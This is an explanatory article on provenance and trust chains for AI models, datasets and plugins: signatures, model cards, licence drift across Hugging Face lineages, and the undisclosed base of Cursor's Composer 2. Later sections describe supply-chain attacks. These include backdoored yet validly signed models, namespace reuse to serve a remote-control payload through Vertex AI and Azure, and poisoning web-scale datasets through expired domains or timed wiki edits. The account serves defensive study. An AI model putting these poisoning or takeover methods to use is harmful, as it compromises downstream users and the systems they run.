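# Provenance and Trust Chains for AI Models, Datasets and Plugins

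## What provenance means and how a chain of trust works

The provenance of an AI system is the record of who made each of its parts, from what inputs and by what process. The record matters because organisations rarely build every part themselves. They download models and datasets from hubs, which are public hosting sites such as Hugging Face, and add software packages and plugins written by other developers. Cost is a major reason. Adapting a general-purpose model to a particular job costs far less than training one, as Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025), so people who can't afford to train a model can still build on one. Each model, dataset, package or plugin is a component, and the earlier models and datasets it derives from are its lineage.

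An invented example shows how long such a lineage can get. A non-profit crawls the web and publishes the text as a dataset, Commonpage. A company trains a language model, Tern, on Commonpage and uploads its weights (the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model behaves) to a hub. A university team fine-tunes Tern, continuing its training on a smaller collection of hospital letters, and releases the result as Tern-Med. A hobbyist known only by a username quantises Tern-Med, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on a cheaper machine, and uploads the copy as Tern-Med-Q4. A software firm uses that copy to build WardNote, an application that summarises patients' letters. A freelance developer writes DoseCheck, a plugin that lets WardNote look up drug doses. A hospital then buys WardNote.

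The hospital has a contract with one of these six makers and has probably never heard of the other five. It trusts them all the same. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists among its definitions of trust a willingness to act on the assertions of other parties. The hospital acts on the firm's assertions, the firm acted on the hobbyist's statement that the file is a smaller Tern-Med, and the hobbyist took the university's word for what Tern-Med was. Most parties in the middle are consumers and producers at once. The Coalition for Secure AI, in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), draws the practical consequence: whoever makes a derived model takes over a producer's duty to keep its provenance claims in order. (The Coalition is an industry project with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others.)

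### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The tools that protect web traffic and software updates can also check such assertions. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The SHA-256 function turns a file of almost any size into 256 bits. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015) calls functions of this family secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or two different files with the same hash. Changing a single bit in Tern's weights will, with very high probability, change the hash. Someone who knows the right hash can therefore download Tern from a stranger's server and check that it arrived intact.

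The hard part of checking a file against its hash is knowing that the hash is the right one. An attacker who can replace the file on a download page can often replace the hash beside it, so the two will still match.

A digital signature closes part of that gap. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer holds two linked keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to hand out. In most of the schemes that NIST approves, the signer computes

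*s* = Sign(private key, H(file)),

where H is the hash function, and publishes *s* with the file. Whoever downloads them computes H(file) afresh and runs

Verify(public key, H(file), *s*),

which accepts only if *s* came from the matching private key and the hash is the one that the key's holder signed. NIST's *Digital Signatures* page lists the two assurances that follow: the claimed signer did sign, and nobody changed the file afterwards. The mathematics has a known weak point, since NIST does not expect the 2023 algorithms to withstand a large quantum computer; in August 2024 the US Secretary of Commerce approved two standards for replacements designed to do so.

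A valid signature does not prove that the signer is who they claim to be. In NIST's example, anyone can generate a valid key pair, sign a file and claim to be the President of the United States, and the signature will verify.

The usual remedy is a certificate, a small file that links a public key to a named owner and is signed by a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for the link. According to the textbook *Computer Security and the Internet*, the signature is the authority's assertion, and relying on it requires trusting the authority to make such assertions competently and reliably. The user must therefore establish whether to trust the authority's key instead of the stranger's. The authority may in turn hold a certificate from a larger authority. *Certification Path Building* (Cooper et al., 2005) describes how an application works back through such a series, validating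 each certificate, until it reaches a public key it already accepts, called the trust anchor.

No other authority vouches for a *trust anchor*, which NIST's glossary describes as an authority "for which trust is assumed", or as a key that users trust because it was built into their hardware or software or reached them by a separate secure route. Anchor certificates are often self-signed, meaning that the owner signs the certificate with the same key it announces, so an impostor's certificate would pass the same check. Authorities can also fail, as DigiNotar did when attackers broke into it in 2011. Meiklejohn and colleagues recount that the response was a system of public logs of every certificate issued. These logs let the owner of a web domain discover a wrongly issued certificate but do not stop an authority from issuing it.

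### How trust passes along the components

A chain of certificates establishes only the signer's name. The components form a separate chain, and a signature on one component does not cover the next. Suppose the company signed Tern and the university signed Tern-Med. Quantising Tern-Med changes its weights, so the university's signature fails on Tern-Med-Q4, as it should, because the university never saw that file.

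The hobbyist can sign the new file and include the hash of the Tern-Med version used to make it in the signed statement. The software firm can then look for the university's signature on that hash, then for the university's own statement about Tern, and so on back to Commonpage. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this signature chaining. Each link depends on a truthful statement from whoever carried out that step. If one step is unsigned or its statement is false, the firm can't verify the file's history before that step. An insider could also alter a model after training ends but before publication, so the Coalition wants producers to sign as early as they can and consumers to verify again just before they load the file.

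### Trusting trust

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a Turing Award lecture, gives the classic argument that even a buyer who carefully inspects every link must still take something on trust. Its example is the compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into the binary file a machine runs. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so an existing copy has to compile each new version.

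Thompson built the attack from two harmless observations. The first is that a program can print an exact copy of its own source, along with any extra text the author includes. The second is that a compiler can retain something its source no longer contains. For example, to add a symbol for the vertical tab character, Thompson wrote its numerical code, 11, into the compiler's source, compiled it, and installed the result. He could then delete the number from the source, because the installed binary already contained it and would copy it into every later version.

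To carry out the attack, he added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and miscompiled it, so that it would accept a password of his choosing as well as the real one. Anybody reading the compiler's source would have noticed this code, so he added a second piece, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces into the compiled binary. He compiled this version once, installed the binary, and removed both pieces from the source. From then on, clean source code produced a corrupt compiler, which produced a corrupt login program, even though no source file contained any trace of the attack.

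Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects a person from untrusted code, and that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote it. He added that he could have planted the bug in an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, where such bugs get harder and harder to find. A note on an annotated copy of his lecture points to a countermeasure in a later doctoral dissertation. The general method is to compile the same source with a second, independent compiler and compare the results. This works only if the second compiler is free of the same trick, so the buyer still has to trust something without proof.

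In the running example, the hobbyist's quantising tool plays the same role as Thompson's compiler. It takes in one model and puts out another, and if somebody has tampered with it, an honest hobbyist will unknowingly sign a corrupt model. This worry has some basis in practice, since Meiklejohn and colleagues mention attacks on services that convert models to safer file formats. The program that verifies signatures also has to be downloaded, so somebody could tamper with it too.

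### Four questions about one file

People who argue about signed models often treat four questions as one: whether the file is unchanged, who published it, how the publisher made it, and whether it is any good.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. An attacker can hide a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) in a model and then sign it, so that the file arrives unchanged and the signing key is correctly identified. An anonymous upload may summarise letters very well. The hobbyist may describe every step truthfully, but quantising may still have damaged how the model handles doses.

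The Coalition for Secure AI sorts signed claims about a model into three kinds, which match the questions fairly closely:

- An integrity claim: identity A attests that model X has this hash.
- A provenance claim: identity A attests that process P produced model X from inputs I.
- A general property claim: identity A attests that model X has property P, for instance a certain score on a benchmark.

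All three categories include an identity A, the party making the claim, so identity has no category of its own. A can be the model's maker, but a hub or a testing laboratory can also sign a claim about somebody else's model. For a property such as accuracy, an outsider's signature may well be more credible than the maker's.

Signing a claim does not make it true. Models on hubs usually come with a model card, a page on which the publisher describes the model. Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that readers have to take the card at face value, since nothing stops a publisher from lying. A signature on the card lets readers check who wrote it and whether its wording has changed. The Coalition says that signing does not in itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. But it overstates the protection on hubs when it writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor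 altering a model. That holds for a consumer who verifies the signature and knows beforehand whose signature to expect. A firm that accepts unsigned files is not protected, because the distributor can leave the signature out.

### The claimant model

A producer's signed claims can be false. Under what the Coalition calls the claimant model, the consumer decides which to believe, so no central body has to certify anyone. The consumer first decides whether to trust the identity behind the claims, then checks the signature, and only then accepts the content. If a claim turns out to be false, the consumer trusts that identity less in future.

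The scheme comes from engineers who build public logs. The *Claimant Model*, from the documentation of the open-source logging system Trillian, defines four roles: a claimant makes a claim, a believer takes an action that would be unreasonable if the claim were false, a verifier can test the claim, and an arbiter acts when the test fails. Every claim must be falsifiable. With web certificates, the browser is the believer. The domain's owner is the verifier, because only the owner can tell that an authority issued a certificate without permission. The arbiter is the browser's vendor, which can remove the authority from its list of trusted authorities.

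It is useful to ask, for each claim, who could find out that it was false. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* gives the example of an imaginary phone maker that signs a short statement making three claims with each software update. The first is that the update's hash belongs to a genuine release, which only the phone maker can confirm. The second is that no other update has the same version number, which anyone can check. The third is that the update is free of known attacks, which a security company would have to check by analysing it. A thief who steals the signing key can put a valid signature on a malicious update. A public log of updates helps only if somebody reads the entries and acts on a suspicious one.

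The claims about Tern-Med-Q4 differ in who can check them. Only the hobbyist knows whether the upload was genuine. Anyone with the benchmark can rerun it to check a claimed score, and someone with a copy of Tern-Med and the same tool can at least try to repeat the quantising. But hardly anyone outside the company can test the claim that Tern was trained only on Commonpage.

How much checking is enough depends on the stakes. Trillian's text distinguishes between acting on a claim and leaving verification for later, which suits cases where the risk is small and the claimant has a good reputation, and waiting until someone has verified the claim. A student trying out Tern-Med-Q4 on a laptop can reasonably act first. A hospital that plans to use it for drug doses has good reason to wait, but may find that nobody verifies some of the claims.

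### What differs from ordinary software

Meiklejohn and colleagues map a model's supply chain onto a program's. Training data corresponds roughly to some of the dependencies, training code to source code, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the finished program. The mapping is close enough that hashes and signatures can be used for models with little change, but it fails at two points in verification.

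A suspicious user can often get a program's source code and read it. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, because they are numbers and no single one corresponds to a rule or an instruction. Users usually cannot inspect the data and process that produced the weights either. Thompson's login bug was remarkable because it survived clean source code, but a model's users have no source code for its behaviour to inspect.

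The other difficulty is that a trained model can rarely be checked by rebuilding it. Some software publishers offer reproducible builds, where the same source always yields a bit-for-bit identical binary. Sigsum, a project for logging signatures, sets out the corresponding claim so that anyone can verify it by rebuilding from the published source and comparing hashes. When a model is trained, the random choices can be fixed in advance, but computers round off when they add fractions, so the order in which thousands of processors add up their results can change the last digits, and the differences accumulate over a long run. A second run of a large model would also cost about as much as the first and require all of the original data, which even an honest company may have reasons to keep private.

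Cryptographers are working on a substitute, a proof that a stated training process produced a given model. Some versions require the trainer to give the verifier the entire dataset. Others keep the data secret but require very large proofs or very long computing times, and in 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of none that had scaled to large models with reasonable overhead. Until one does, anyone relying on a provenance claim about the training of a model like Tern mostly has to trust the company that signed it.

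## How models and datasets lose the record of their origin

Even when a company signs a claim about how it trained its model, the buyer still has to decide whether to believe it. Most models on public hubs come with no such claim, signed or unsigned. Of the 1,922,385 models that Hugging Face hosted in August 2025, only 7.1% had a training dataset listed in their metadata (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 2026).

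Models and datasets can lose the record of their origin even if nobody deletes anything. When someone makes one component from another, the new file comes with only what its maker chose to write down, so the next person in the chain can pass on no more than that.

### Datasheets and model cards

Makers of datasets and models put most of what they write down into datasheets or model cards. A datasheet describes a dataset. Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), and *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists its headings as motivation, composition, collection process, processing, uses, maintenance and distribution. A model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a model's performance, limitations and ethical considerations. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and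 Kleinberg found that 67% of the 1.86 million models they collected from Hugging Face had a card. The median card was about 240 words long.

On Hugging Face the card is a README file with a header of machine-readable fields. A publisher can use the header to state the licence, the training datasets and the base model (the earlier model from which this one derives). The fields are optional, and the hub shows visitors whatever the publisher entered.

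Even a completed field may not fully identify a source. The base-model field gives the parent's account and name but no hash, so it does not identify which version of the parent the maker used. Dataset names are often incomplete too. Jewitt and colleagues tried to match 12,514 of them to datasets on the hub and could match only 10,193.

Datasheets also scale badly. Even if every dataset has one, someone who trains on several hundred datasets can't easily combine the datasheets into a single description. Mahari's group therefore built a tool that generates a Data Provenance Card, a structured bibliography of the datasets in a collection. The next person who combines collections can add entries to it.

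### From web pages to dataset collections

Datasets begin to lose the record of their origin before anyone trains a model. When the non-profit in the running example crawls a web page for Commonpage, its crawler copies the text but not the author's name, the site's terms of use or the date of writing, unless the non-profit has designed the dataset to keep them. Organisations that release datasets often only download and compile text that other people wrote, as Mahari and colleagues note, yet most seem to assume that they alone own the result.

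Other developers then bundle finished datasets into collections. The Flan Collection, a popular set of training examples for language models, contains 450 datasets. People who train on such a large collection tend to cite the collection but not the datasets in it, and after several rounds of repackaging, the record of the original sources is often lost.

In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning experts, tried to reconstruct the missing records of 44 widely used text collections for fine-tuning language models. The collections contained 1,858 datasets. For each dataset, annotators looked for a licence that its creators had given to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. They searched the research papers, GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (a site that indexed papers with their code and data), then compared their findings with the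 licence shown on each of the three sites.

GitHub showed no licence for 72% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70% and Hugging Face for 69%. The annotators found a licence for all but 31%. Hugging Face, where people download the data, listed 1,289 datasets without a licence, but their authors had stated one elsewhere for 894 of them.

Mahari and colleagues also report error rates above 50%. On Hugging Face, only 35% of datasets were shown with the same category of licence that their creators had chosen. In about three quarters of the mismatches, though, the site showed no licence even though the creators had chosen one.

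A licence label that is too permissive can do more harm than a missing one, because people act on it. The group counted labels as too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These shares include restricted datasets for which the site showed no licence, so the share with a wrong label is smaller. Of the 432 datasets whose authors allowed only non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face presented 122 as open to commercial use. Contributors had often applied the licence for a repository's code to the data. Some of the restrictions are debatable. The group treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, but they are a contract that forbids customers to build competing models from its outputs, and they may not bind people who got the outputs from somebody else.

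Finding out where the text came from took more work, because the collections seldom listed their original sources. Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to find them. Wikipedia was the most common source, but 7% of the datasets drew on web pages that the dataset creators never identified.

Repackaging can make it impossible to keep the original licences. Some 30% of the licences contain a share-alike clause, which requires anything made from the data to carry the same licence. A collection that combines different share-alike licences cannot satisfy them all, and its makers often replace them with stricter or looser terms. These figures describe one kind of dataset in 2023, and the group published its corrected records, so the figures are now mainly a historical baseline.

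### Training

During training, the program reads Commonpage in small batches and adjusts Tern's weights slightly after each one. The file it saves at the end contains the weights but no list of what it read. The company still has that list in its scripts and logs, but nobody else can see it until someone copies it to the model card.

The figure of 7.1% is only a rough measure of how often publishers disclose their training data. Jewitt and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pepe and colleagues, *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (2024), for a share of about 14%, and do not explain the difference. The hub's rapid growth between the two counts could have changed the share, as could a different choice of models. The models counted for the lower share include many quantised copies, whose makers used no new training data and may have left the dataset field blank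 for that reason. On the other hand, a model counts as disclosing its data if its card names one dataset, even if its maker used fifty.

By either figure, at least five in six models have no machine-readable statement of their training data. Some of their model cards may mention the data in prose, but programs that collect metadata will miss it.

### Fine-tuning

Publishers declare base models more often than datasets. Jewitt and colleagues found the base-model field filled in for 568,496 models, or 29.6%. The other 70.4% include original models, which have no base to declare. Nobody knows how many of those there are, so the share of derived models that fail to name a parent is also unknown.

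Laufer and colleagues built family trees from the parent links that publishers do declare, and compared the cards of parents and children. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 declared derivatives over five generations. Across the hub, the parent's card is on average about twice as long as the child's, a difference of some 5,000 characters. About 30% of derived models have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these words on fine-tuned models and adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a base model), but not on merged or quantised models. They infer that some training libraries write a card at the end of a run and that many people publish it unchanged.

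A short model card may lose little information if it links to a full description of the parent model. The university could reasonably describe only the hospital letters on Tern-Med's card and link to Tern's card for the rest. This works as long as the link is correct and the company keeps Tern's page online.

Licences are a better test, because a child with a different licence from its parent gives readers different information about what they may do. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between parents and children, and in 15% of them the child had a different licence. The ordering of licences that best fitted the direction of these changes accounted for 84% of them. It placed the commercial licences of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama mostly near the start and looser ones towards the end.

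The record of a licence's restrictions can be lost when someone releases a derived model under a different licence. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids certain uses. When developers change the licence on a model derived from Gemma, they most often switch to Apache-2.0 or MIT, permissive licences that contain no such restrictions. If Tern had a licence like Gemma's and the university labelled Tern-Med as MIT, the hobbyist who read only Tern-Med's card would not learn of the restrictions.

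Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. But their data contain labels, not motives, and careless use of a template would produce the same drift. They also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent have metadata more similar to each other's than to the parent's, as one would expect if many people used the same few tools and kept the default settings.

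### Merging, quantising and re-uploading

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Each parent model has its own licence, datasets and ancestors, so a complete record must trace all of them. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their comparison of relatives, partly because a family that contains them no longer forms a tree. If a maker merges two models but names only one, the record omits the other's ancestry, and the model card gives readers no sign that anything is missing.

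Quantising should lose the least of a model's record, because the new model has one parent and its maker added no data. But its hash doesn't match the parent's, so the connection depends on what was written by whoever quantised it, who may have had no contact with the original makers. In the running example, the hobbyist knows only what the university put on Tern-Med's card, and cannot restore what the university left out.

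Re-uploading a model loses the record of its origin even when the weights are unchanged. Someone can download Tern-Med and upload the identical file to another account with an empty model card. The hash would still match the university's copy, but only someone who already suspected a connection would think to compare them. Creation dates do not always show which copy came first, because Hugging Face began recording them on 2 March 2022 and assigned that date to every model already there.

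### Tracing notices from datasets to applications

Licences make it possible to measure how much information survives from a work's origin to its final reuse. MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause allow nearly any reuse, provided that people who redistribute the work keep the licence text and the copyright notice. The notice names the rights holder, so keeping it preserves a small piece of the work's provenance. Jewitt and colleagues checked whether reusers meet these conditions, and they use the term "permissive washing" for labelling a component as permissive without including the documents that the licence requires.

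The researchers first looked for chains they could follow from end to end. From the 1.9 million models they kept those that at least one user had liked, and added every ancestor that these models declared. This left 152,246 models. For 39,942 of them, the researchers could identify a training dataset from the model's own card or an ancestor's. They searched GitHub for code that contained each model's full name, then parsed the Python files to confirm that the program loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. They dropped projects that nobody had starred.

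The result was 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. They connect 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. The chains far outnumber these components because one popular dataset or model can appear in thousands of chains.

The researchers then narrowed the set to 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had one of the three permissive labels. They ran ScanCode, a tool that recognises licences, on the files in each repository likely to contain legal text. A component passed if the tool found at least 90% of the licence's wording and at least one copyright notice.

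| Component | Number checked | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better than the rest. Among the 15 verified organisations with the most followers on Hugging Face, 7 of 462 components had both documents.

The design of the two sites probably explains much of the gap. GitHub shows a project as a tree of files, and developers by convention put a file named LICENSE at the top. On Hugging Face, publishers state the licence in the header of the card, and 97.0% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models keep their licence information in the README. Later users therefore have no licence text to copy. The model *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, for instance, has an Apache-2.0 label but no licence text, and 907 of the applications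 in the study depend on it.

In a second test, Jewitt and colleagues took the few datasets and models that had passed the first and searched for their copyright notices in the components made from them, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Models preserved the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 links (27.59%), and applications preserved the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 links (5.75%). Of the 2,227 applications that depended on at least one dataset or model with a proper notice, 142 contained at least one such notice.

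The figure for datasets is based on little evidence. Even if the 58 links were a random sample, 16 successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 18% and 40%, and the links all start from a pool of 23 datasets. The figure for applications is based on a larger sample, but it also needs careful interpretation, because an application usually loads a model by name and fetches it from the hub when it runs, so its GitHub repository may contain no copy of the model. A missing notice then shows that the repository does not record where the model came from, but does not by itself prove a breach of the licence. The researchers say they do not decide whether any dataset's licence binds a given model, which is a question for the law on liability.

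Technical limits matter less to the main result. Searching for exact wording misses rephrased notices. Choosing files by name misses licences in unusual places, but in a check of 1,089 repositories it missed every licence in only 2.2% of the models and 1.4% of the datasets that had one. That is far too few to explain a gap of more than 90 percentage points.

The largest uncertainty concerns the models the study could not include. The audit covers only chains for which somebody declared the training data, and most publishers do not declare it. Those who do may also be more careful about licences, in which case licensing practices would be worse in the rest of the hub. Jewitt and colleagues consider the direction of the bias ambiguous and do not extend their rates for notices to the whole hub.

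### When the labels disagree

A component can keep its licence and still conflict with the licences of the components it came from. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, traced 12,180 GitHub projects to the 3,988 language models they load and to 708 datasets behind those models. They found that 35.4% of these components had no declared licence. Individuals released 902 of the models without one, compared with 339 from companies.

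To find conflicts, the researchers recorded whether each licence allows, forbids or requires specific actions, such as commercial use or modification. They flagged a conflict when a component's licence was more permissive than that of the component it depends on. By this method, 52% of the chains contained at least one conflict.

That percentage depends heavily on the rules of comparison. The researchers assumed that a licence withheld any right it did not mention, and they counted missing licences as conflicts. One of the most common conflicts was a project with an MIT licence that used a model under Apache-2.0. Developers routinely combine these two licences. Apache-2.0 has patent and attribution terms that MIT lacks, but few people would equate that pairing with ignoring a ban on commercial use.

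Developers' reactions give some idea of how many conflicts matter in practice. Wang and colleagues reported 60 conflicts to the projects concerned. By the time of writing, developers had confirmed 11, of which they had fixed 8. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved licences written specially for AI models. Developers may have disagreed with the remaining reports or not replied, which is common on Hugging Face. Half of the discussions about model licences that the researchers sampled there were still open, compared with 12% of the licence issues on GitHub.

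### Why makers leave gaps and users do not trace them

In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) asked why people leave fields empty, which counting the empty fields does not explain. They questioned 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in projects on GitHub.

Of the producers who answered, 64% said that time pressure always or often kept them from documenting a model completely. The technical difficulty of capturing every detail was a reason for 38%, and 28% said they had no clear standard for what to include. Fewer pointed to competition (13%) or confidential details of the base model (10%).

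Producers and users also disagree about where information belongs. For example, 67.5% of producers put the training settings in the README, while 42.0% of users expect them in a configuration file. The two groups gave significantly different answers for 16 of the 20 types of information in the survey. Some information that seems lost is therefore in a repository file that the user did not open.

Few people follow a model's ancestry for more than one step. Among producers, 27.9% had traced a model beyond its immediate parent, as had 31.4% of users. The obstacles they reported match the losses at each stage of the chain:

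| Obstacle to tracing lineage | Producers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across several sites | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Creators did not document the base model | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping adaptations | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| No link from the derived model to its parent | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No standard format for lineage | 34.0% | 27.4% |

Ajibode and colleagues conclude that people want to trace lineage and that incomplete documentation stops them, but their own results leave some doubt about the demand. When asked to choose their three main worries about reusing a model, only 16.0% of producers and 6.3% of users chose hidden or undocumented upstream models. Users worried much more that a model would perform worse than its publisher claimed. A producer short of time has little reason to document a model's lineage when few users ask for it.

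People who check a base model mostly read the same metadata fields that other publishers filled in or left blank. About 60% of producers and 40% of users rely on the hub's metadata, while 24% of producers and 15% of users audit the model by hand or inspect its weights.

The survey is limited because between 5% and 7% of the people invited took part, all of them had a public email address, and they described their own behaviour. Somebody who hides a model's origin on purpose is unlikely to say so in a questionnaire. Mahari and colleagues put more weight on deliberate silence. They write that people are discouraged from acknowledging sources by the effort of attributing material on a modern scale and by the copyright scrutiny that results from disclosure. The two accounts may describe different people, since a volunteer who publishes a few models a year mainly lacks time, whereas a company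 that sells access to a model also has to consider lawsuits and competitors.

### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base

Commercial products can break the provenance chain more completely than an empty model card does, because customers often send requests to the company's servers and receive only the answers, not the model file. Without the file, they cannot check the model's metadata or compute its hash, so the company's announcement may be their only account of where the model came from.

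Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, launched a model named Composer 2 in March 2026 and described it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. A developer who posts on X as Fynn found out within hours by sending Cursor's requests through a local proxy, a program that displays the traffic between an application and the internet. One request contained the model's identifier in plain text.

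Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi after users noticed references to Kimi and asked for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, replied that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base and the rest went into Cursor's own training.

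If the figure in that reply is right, Cursor did much more than rename somebody else's model. But a model that starts from Kimi's weights still derives from Kimi, however long the later training lasts. A customer who wanted to know what data had shaped Composer 2 would have to ask Moonshot as well as Cursor, and could not have known to do so from the announcement.

The discovery also depended on luck, because Fynn read a label that Cursor had left visible. If Cursor had used a neutral identifier, an investigator would instead have needed tests that compare the behaviour or weights of two models.

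Cursor's later *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in more detail how the company trained an existing general-purpose model in two stages, continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies that model as Kimi, which has open weights, and says that Cursor used the same method for the next version, Composer 2.5. The article lists the additional data used to train Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

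## How a trusted name or web address comes to deliver something else

Most programs that use a model request it by name. In the running example, WardNote might contain a line that uses a software library to load *nightheron/Tern-Med-Q4*, where "nightheron" is the hobbyist's username on the hub. The hub looks up the name and sends whatever files are stored under it at that moment.

Names and web addresses are convenient because their owners can correct a file or move it to another server without contacting every user. But the file can also change without users knowing, and the name itself can pass to a new owner. A hash can't be reassigned this way because it depends only on the file's contents.

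### Names that change hands

Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's account name and its title, in the form Author/ModelName. When someone deletes an account, anyone can register its name, according to *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A stranger who does this can upload a model with the old title, and every program that still requests the model by name will then receive the stranger's files.

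Suppose the hobbyist deletes the nightheron account. Requests for the model now fail with a 404 (page not found) error, which gives the software firm a chance to notice. If a stranger then registers "nightheron" and uploads a model called Tern-Med-Q4, the error disappears. An engineer who had blamed the hub for the error might assume that the hub had fixed it.

A transfer of ownership gives no such warning. Suppose the university moves Tern-Med from its medical school's account to a new central account. When a program requests the model under its old name, the hub returns code 307, a redirect, and supplies the model from its new location. Users' programs keep working, so they have no reason to update the name in their code. The redirect survives even if the medical school deletes its old account. It breaks only when a stranger registers that account name and uploads a model with the same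 title. The hub then serves the stranger's model, and users see no error.

Code-hosting sites have a similar problem. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns owners not to reuse a renamed repository's old name, because doing so breaks the redirect to the new one. GitHub does not redirect actions, which are reusable steps in automated builds. A build that uses an action's old name fails with an error, which is less convenient for developers but alerts them that something has moved.

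Saraf and Balassiano tested the takeover on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers choose a Hugging Face model from a catalogue and run it on Google's machines. Google marks models with a green tick if it has verified that they can be deployed. They found several models still marked as verified although their publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. They registered one of these account names and uploaded a model under the old name, containing a hidden program that would give them remote control of the machine running it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to a container, an isolated environment with limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud.

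The researchers repeated the test on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, and obtained the same permissions as the endpoint (the service running the model). An attacker could have used these permissions as a foothold in a customer's Azure environment. They removed the hidden program after both tests.

A customer can therefore receive a stranger's model without visiting Hugging Face. Kaggle, Google's data-science site, also listed several models with reusable names. The researchers found thousands of GitHub projects, some of them well known, that referred to such models. The names appeared in the main code, default settings and example notebooks.

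These results show that the method works, but not how often criminals have used it. Saraf and Balassiano describe no real attack, and they count "thousands" of projects without saying how many are still in use.

The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. A stranger could still register a name between scans, and the researchers do not say whether a scan would detect a change in an account's owner. They also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but report no change by either company. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* also mentions action only by Google.

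It is unclear whether Hugging Face has changed its rule since September 2025. The March 2025 version of its *Repository Settings* set out who could move a repository and to which account. For example, an organisation's administrator could transfer a model to another organisation in which they had write access. The document had no rule about the names of deleted accounts. Hugging Face could stop the takeovers by permanently retiring those names, but it would then have to refuse some names to honest newcomers.

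### Datasets that consist of web addresses

Some large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who wants to train on them downloads the images from the original sites. This saves the publisher the cost of storing the images and the legal risk of redistributing them. But two people who download the images from the same list a year apart may get different images, and both sets may differ from what the publisher saw.

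An attacker can exploit the delay by buying expired domains. A website's owner rents its domain name and loses it if they stop paying. Whoever rents the name next controls every address under it, including those on the dataset's list, and can put a different image at each one. The list will still pair the new image with the old caption.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated that an attacker could have bought enough expired domains for $60 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images it lists. The price depended on which domains had expired at the time, so it is not a current estimate.

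The same paper described an attack on datasets built from snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach a page can insert false text just before then. A volunteer may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot will keep it. Commonpage has the same weakness, because an attacker who alters a page before the crawler arrives can get the altered text into the next release. Buying an old domain, however, does not change a release that is already out, because the non-profit publishes copies of the text.

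Publishers can protect a list of image links by adding a hash for each image, so that users can reject any file that doesn't match. But websites often resize or recompress their pictures for ordinary reasons. A strict check will reject these harmless files along with the malicious ones, and the usable dataset will shrink as the list ages. Publishers who distribute the images themselves avoid that loss but take on storage costs and legal risk. Hashes cannot help if somebody altered an image before the publisher first saved it, since the publisher would compute the hash from the altered version.

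### Lookalike repositories

An attacker may not need to take over a trusted name if people will mistake a similar one for it. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. According to The Hacker News (2026), the genuine repository was *openai/privacy-filter*. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer identified malicious code in another repository, *Open-OSS/privacy-filter*.

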